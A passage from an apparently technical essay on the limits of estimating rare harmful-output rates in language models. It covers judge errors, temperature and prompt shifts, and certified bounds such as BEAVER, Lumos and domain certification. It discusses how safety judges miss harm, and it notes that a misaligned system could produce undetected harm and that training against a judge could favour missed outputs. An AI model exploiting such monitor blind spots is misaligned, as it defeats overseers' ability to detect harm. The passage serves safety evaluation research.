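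Published tests of such corrections cover much easier cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates datasets of 2,000 items with true rates between 0.1 and 0.9, and draws the calibration set at random from the full data. At a true rate of $10^{-6}$, a random set of 2,000 outputs would almost never contain a harmful one, and without one it would provide no information about $s$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the calibration set is small, often most severely with a weak judge.

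Having people check the flagged outputs is more practical. In the example, ten million direct samples would give about 1,010 flagged outputs, of which ten would be truly harmful. People can feasibly read that many, and doing so removes the false alarms without an estimate of $f$.

### Harm that the judge misses

Missed harm is more dangerous because it makes the limit too low. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful outputs and flags none of $n$ direct samples, the upper limit on $p$ is $3/(sn)$ rather than $3/n$. Missing half of the harmful outputs at random therefore only doubles the limit. But if the judge never detects some kind of harm, its results put no upper limit on the probability of that kind, however many outputs it checks. People could search the unflagged outputs for missed harm, but at a true rate of $10^{-6}$ they would have to read about a million to find one harmful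 example.

Judges seem to miss some kinds of harm much more than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. A value of $s$ measured on violent text would therefore be too optimistic for bad financial advice. Angell and colleagues also note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

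A judge's error rate can also change with the type of text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from typical adversarial evaluations and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. One possible explanation in the paper is that adversarial prompts can produce distorted text, unlike the harmful responses the judges learned to recognize. Text from a heavily steered model may cause similar errors, though the paper studied attacks rather than importance sampling.

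Even a careful audit may be too small to help with rare events. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measured both kinds of error on 100 examples, half of them safe, and repeated the tests after changing the style of the text or modifying it to make the judge misclassify it. A sample of this size is enough to reveal large weaknesses, but a judge that flagged none of the 50 safe examples could still have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, which is 600 times the rate in the example above.

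The KL bound covers only outputs that the judge flags, so it doesn't limit the rate of harmful outputs that the judge misses. If developers use the same judge as part of the training reward, optimization may favor those missed outputs. The rate of harmful outputs would then rise while the rate of flagged outputs stayed within its limit.

### A limit applies to one setting

Even with a perfect judge and complete coverage, an upper limit would apply only to the combination of prompts and decoding rules that was tested. If testers show that the average probability of harmful output over their prompts is at most $10^{-6}$, but 0.1% of real users' prompts are of a kind the testers never tried, the limit for actual use rises to about $10^{-3}$, because without further information every one of those prompts could produce harmful output. The limit would be $10^{-5}$ if no prompt were more than ten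 times as common among users as among testers. But a new kind of prompt violates that condition, and harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability by orders of magnitude.

Decoding temperature also has a large effect. A temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a harmful response depends on three unlikely tokens, each with probability $10^{-3}$ at temperature 1, and one other token has nearly all the remaining probability at each of those steps.

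| Temperature | Probability of all three tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1.4\times10^{-13}$ |
| 1.0 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 1.3 | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |

A limit measured at temperature 0.7 could therefore be thousands of times too low for a product that runs at 1.0. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which direct sampling found no harmful responses to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Some decoding rules remove the least likely tokens altogether, which can make a harmful response impossible, but only while the rule is on. In the KL argument, $p$ and the divergence must both refer to the same decoding settings.

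Harmful output has more opportunities to appear in a longer response. In Yang and colleagues' reference values for GPT-2 Small, the odd token "RandomRedditor" has a probability of $1.4\times10^{-9}$ of appearing in 10 tokens, $3.4\times10^{-9}$ in 30 and $5.4\times10^{-9}$ in 50. The increase is modest because the event is a single token. An event that needs many steps, such as an agent obtaining permissions and then deleting data, may be impossible in a short output and much more likely in a long one. In a conversation, the probability also depends on how the user replies. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user with another model, but the result then holds only for users who behave like the simulation.

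### Assumptions that would give an upper limit

A useful upper limit needs some reason to believe that unseen outputs resemble the observed ones. For importance sampling, it would be enough to know that the altered model makes every harmful output at least $c$ times as probable as the reference model does. Adding up over the event gives $r\ge cp$, where $r$ is the altered model's rate of harm, and therefore

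$$p\le\frac rc.$$

If $c$ were a million and the altered model produced harm in 10% of its outputs, $p$ could be at most $10^{-7}$, and a few hundred samples would measure $r$ well enough. But $c$ is hard to establish for outputs that nobody has seen, because their probability may have increased by less than that of any observed output. The lopsided altered model made every direct answer 4.5 billion times as probable, but it made the missing stories only about 11,000 times as probable.

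Proof that the probability of harm changes little between similar prompts would help in much the same way. If someone could prove that changing one word in a prompt changes this probability by at most a factor of two, an upper limit for one prompt, multiplied by 1,024, would hold for every prompt within ten such changes. But ordinary rewording has large effects, which suggests that the true factor is much higher and that the extended limits would be useless after a few changes.

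Methods that work on activations, such as the splitting method of Parulekar and Liu, lack a limit on how much the fitted distribution can differ from the true one. If someone proved that real activations fall in the harmful region at most twice as often as the fitted distribution implies, doubling the calculated probability would give an upper limit, apart from sampling error. Ordinary samples cannot verify such a bound, because if none of $n$ activations fall in the region, we can again conclude only that its probability is below about $3/n$.

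### Published attempts at certified bounds

A proof about the network could in principle replace these assumptions. Nazeri and colleagues note that formal verification has advanced significantly for feedforward and convolutional networks, but the transformer work they cite concerns robustness to adversarial changes in the input, not the probability of rare outputs. Their method treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It first searches branches that are fairly probable and whose activations point in a harmful direction. Whenever the judge flags a partial response, the method adds that response's exact probability to a running total.

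The total is a lower limit on $p$, however poor the search, because leaving out branches can only make it smaller. This assumes that a response with a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows. The assumption holds for the banned words used in most of the experiments, but a judge that evaluates the whole response might classify it as harmless if the text goes on to condemn what it quoted.

In one test on Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, the lower limit was $4\times10^{-7}$. Direct sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens gave an upper limit of 0.052, more than 100,000 times higher. That budget covers only about 70 short responses. More sampling would lower the upper limit, but only to roughly $3/n$ after $n$ responses, as long as none were harmful. Finding harm by a clever search therefore shows that a model is not perfectly safe, but it doesn't help to show that harm is rare.

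*BEAVER* (2025) calculates limits in both directions from such a tree. The upper limit on harm is the probability of all the harmful responses found plus the probability of every unfinished branch. This limit is guaranteed, has no sampling error, and may be practical to calculate when the output is short and highly predictable. For open-ended text, the unfinished branches make up most of the limit. If a search skipped tokens with a combined probability of only 0.1% at each step and followed every other branch to the end, 9.5% of the probability would still be unresolved after 100 tokens. An upper limit of $10^{-9}$ requires resolving all but a billionth of the model's output distribution, including nearly all of its harmless text. A proof that harm is very unlikely after a certain opening, such as a refusal, would resolve many branches at once, but it would have to cover every possible continuation.

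*Lumos* (2025) reports certified limits over a specified distribution of prompts, using 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) for each of ten requests. The median certified range for the probability of safe behavior was 57% to 100% for Llama-3.2-3B and 77% to 100% for Qwen3-4B. These ranges allow harm rates anywhere from zero to 43% for Llama and from zero to 23% for Qwen. Such a test can expose very unsafe behavior, since for some requests the upper limit on the probability of safe behavior was only 21%, but its ranges are far too wide to show that harmful outputs are rare.

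Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain upper limits that hold for every possible prompt, by changing the system instead of analyzing it as it is. They train a small guide model $G$ only on text from the permitted subject, such as medical questions, and never show it the user's prompt. The main model $L$ proposes a response of $N$ tokens, and a filter accepts it only if

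$$\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le2^{kN}.$$

After $R$ rejections, the system declines to answer. Each attempt produces a given response $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so the whole system produces it with probability at most $R\,2^{kN}G(y)$. This bound holds for any prompt, because an attacker can change what $L$ proposes but cannot change $G$.

The same filter could enforce a cap on probability ratios for an optimized policy. If the policy replaces $L$ and the reference model replaces $G$, a system that rejects every response whose ratio exceeds $c$ would satisfy $q\le Rcp$. The filter would check each response before releasing it, so developers would not need to verify the ratio for unseen responses in advance. However, the system would refuse more often and might reject useful responses that the reference model rarely writes.

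The filter still doesn't give an upper limit on $p$. Emde and colleagues certify individual responses and say that adding up the limits over all forbidden responses is intractable, so they use the largest limit in a finite test set instead. But a million forbidden responses, each with a limit of $10^{-9}$, could have a total probability of $10^{-3}$. If all responses had the same length, the limit on the total would be $R\,2^{kN}$ times the probability that the guide model writes anything forbidden. That is also a rare-event probability and would need its own upper limit.
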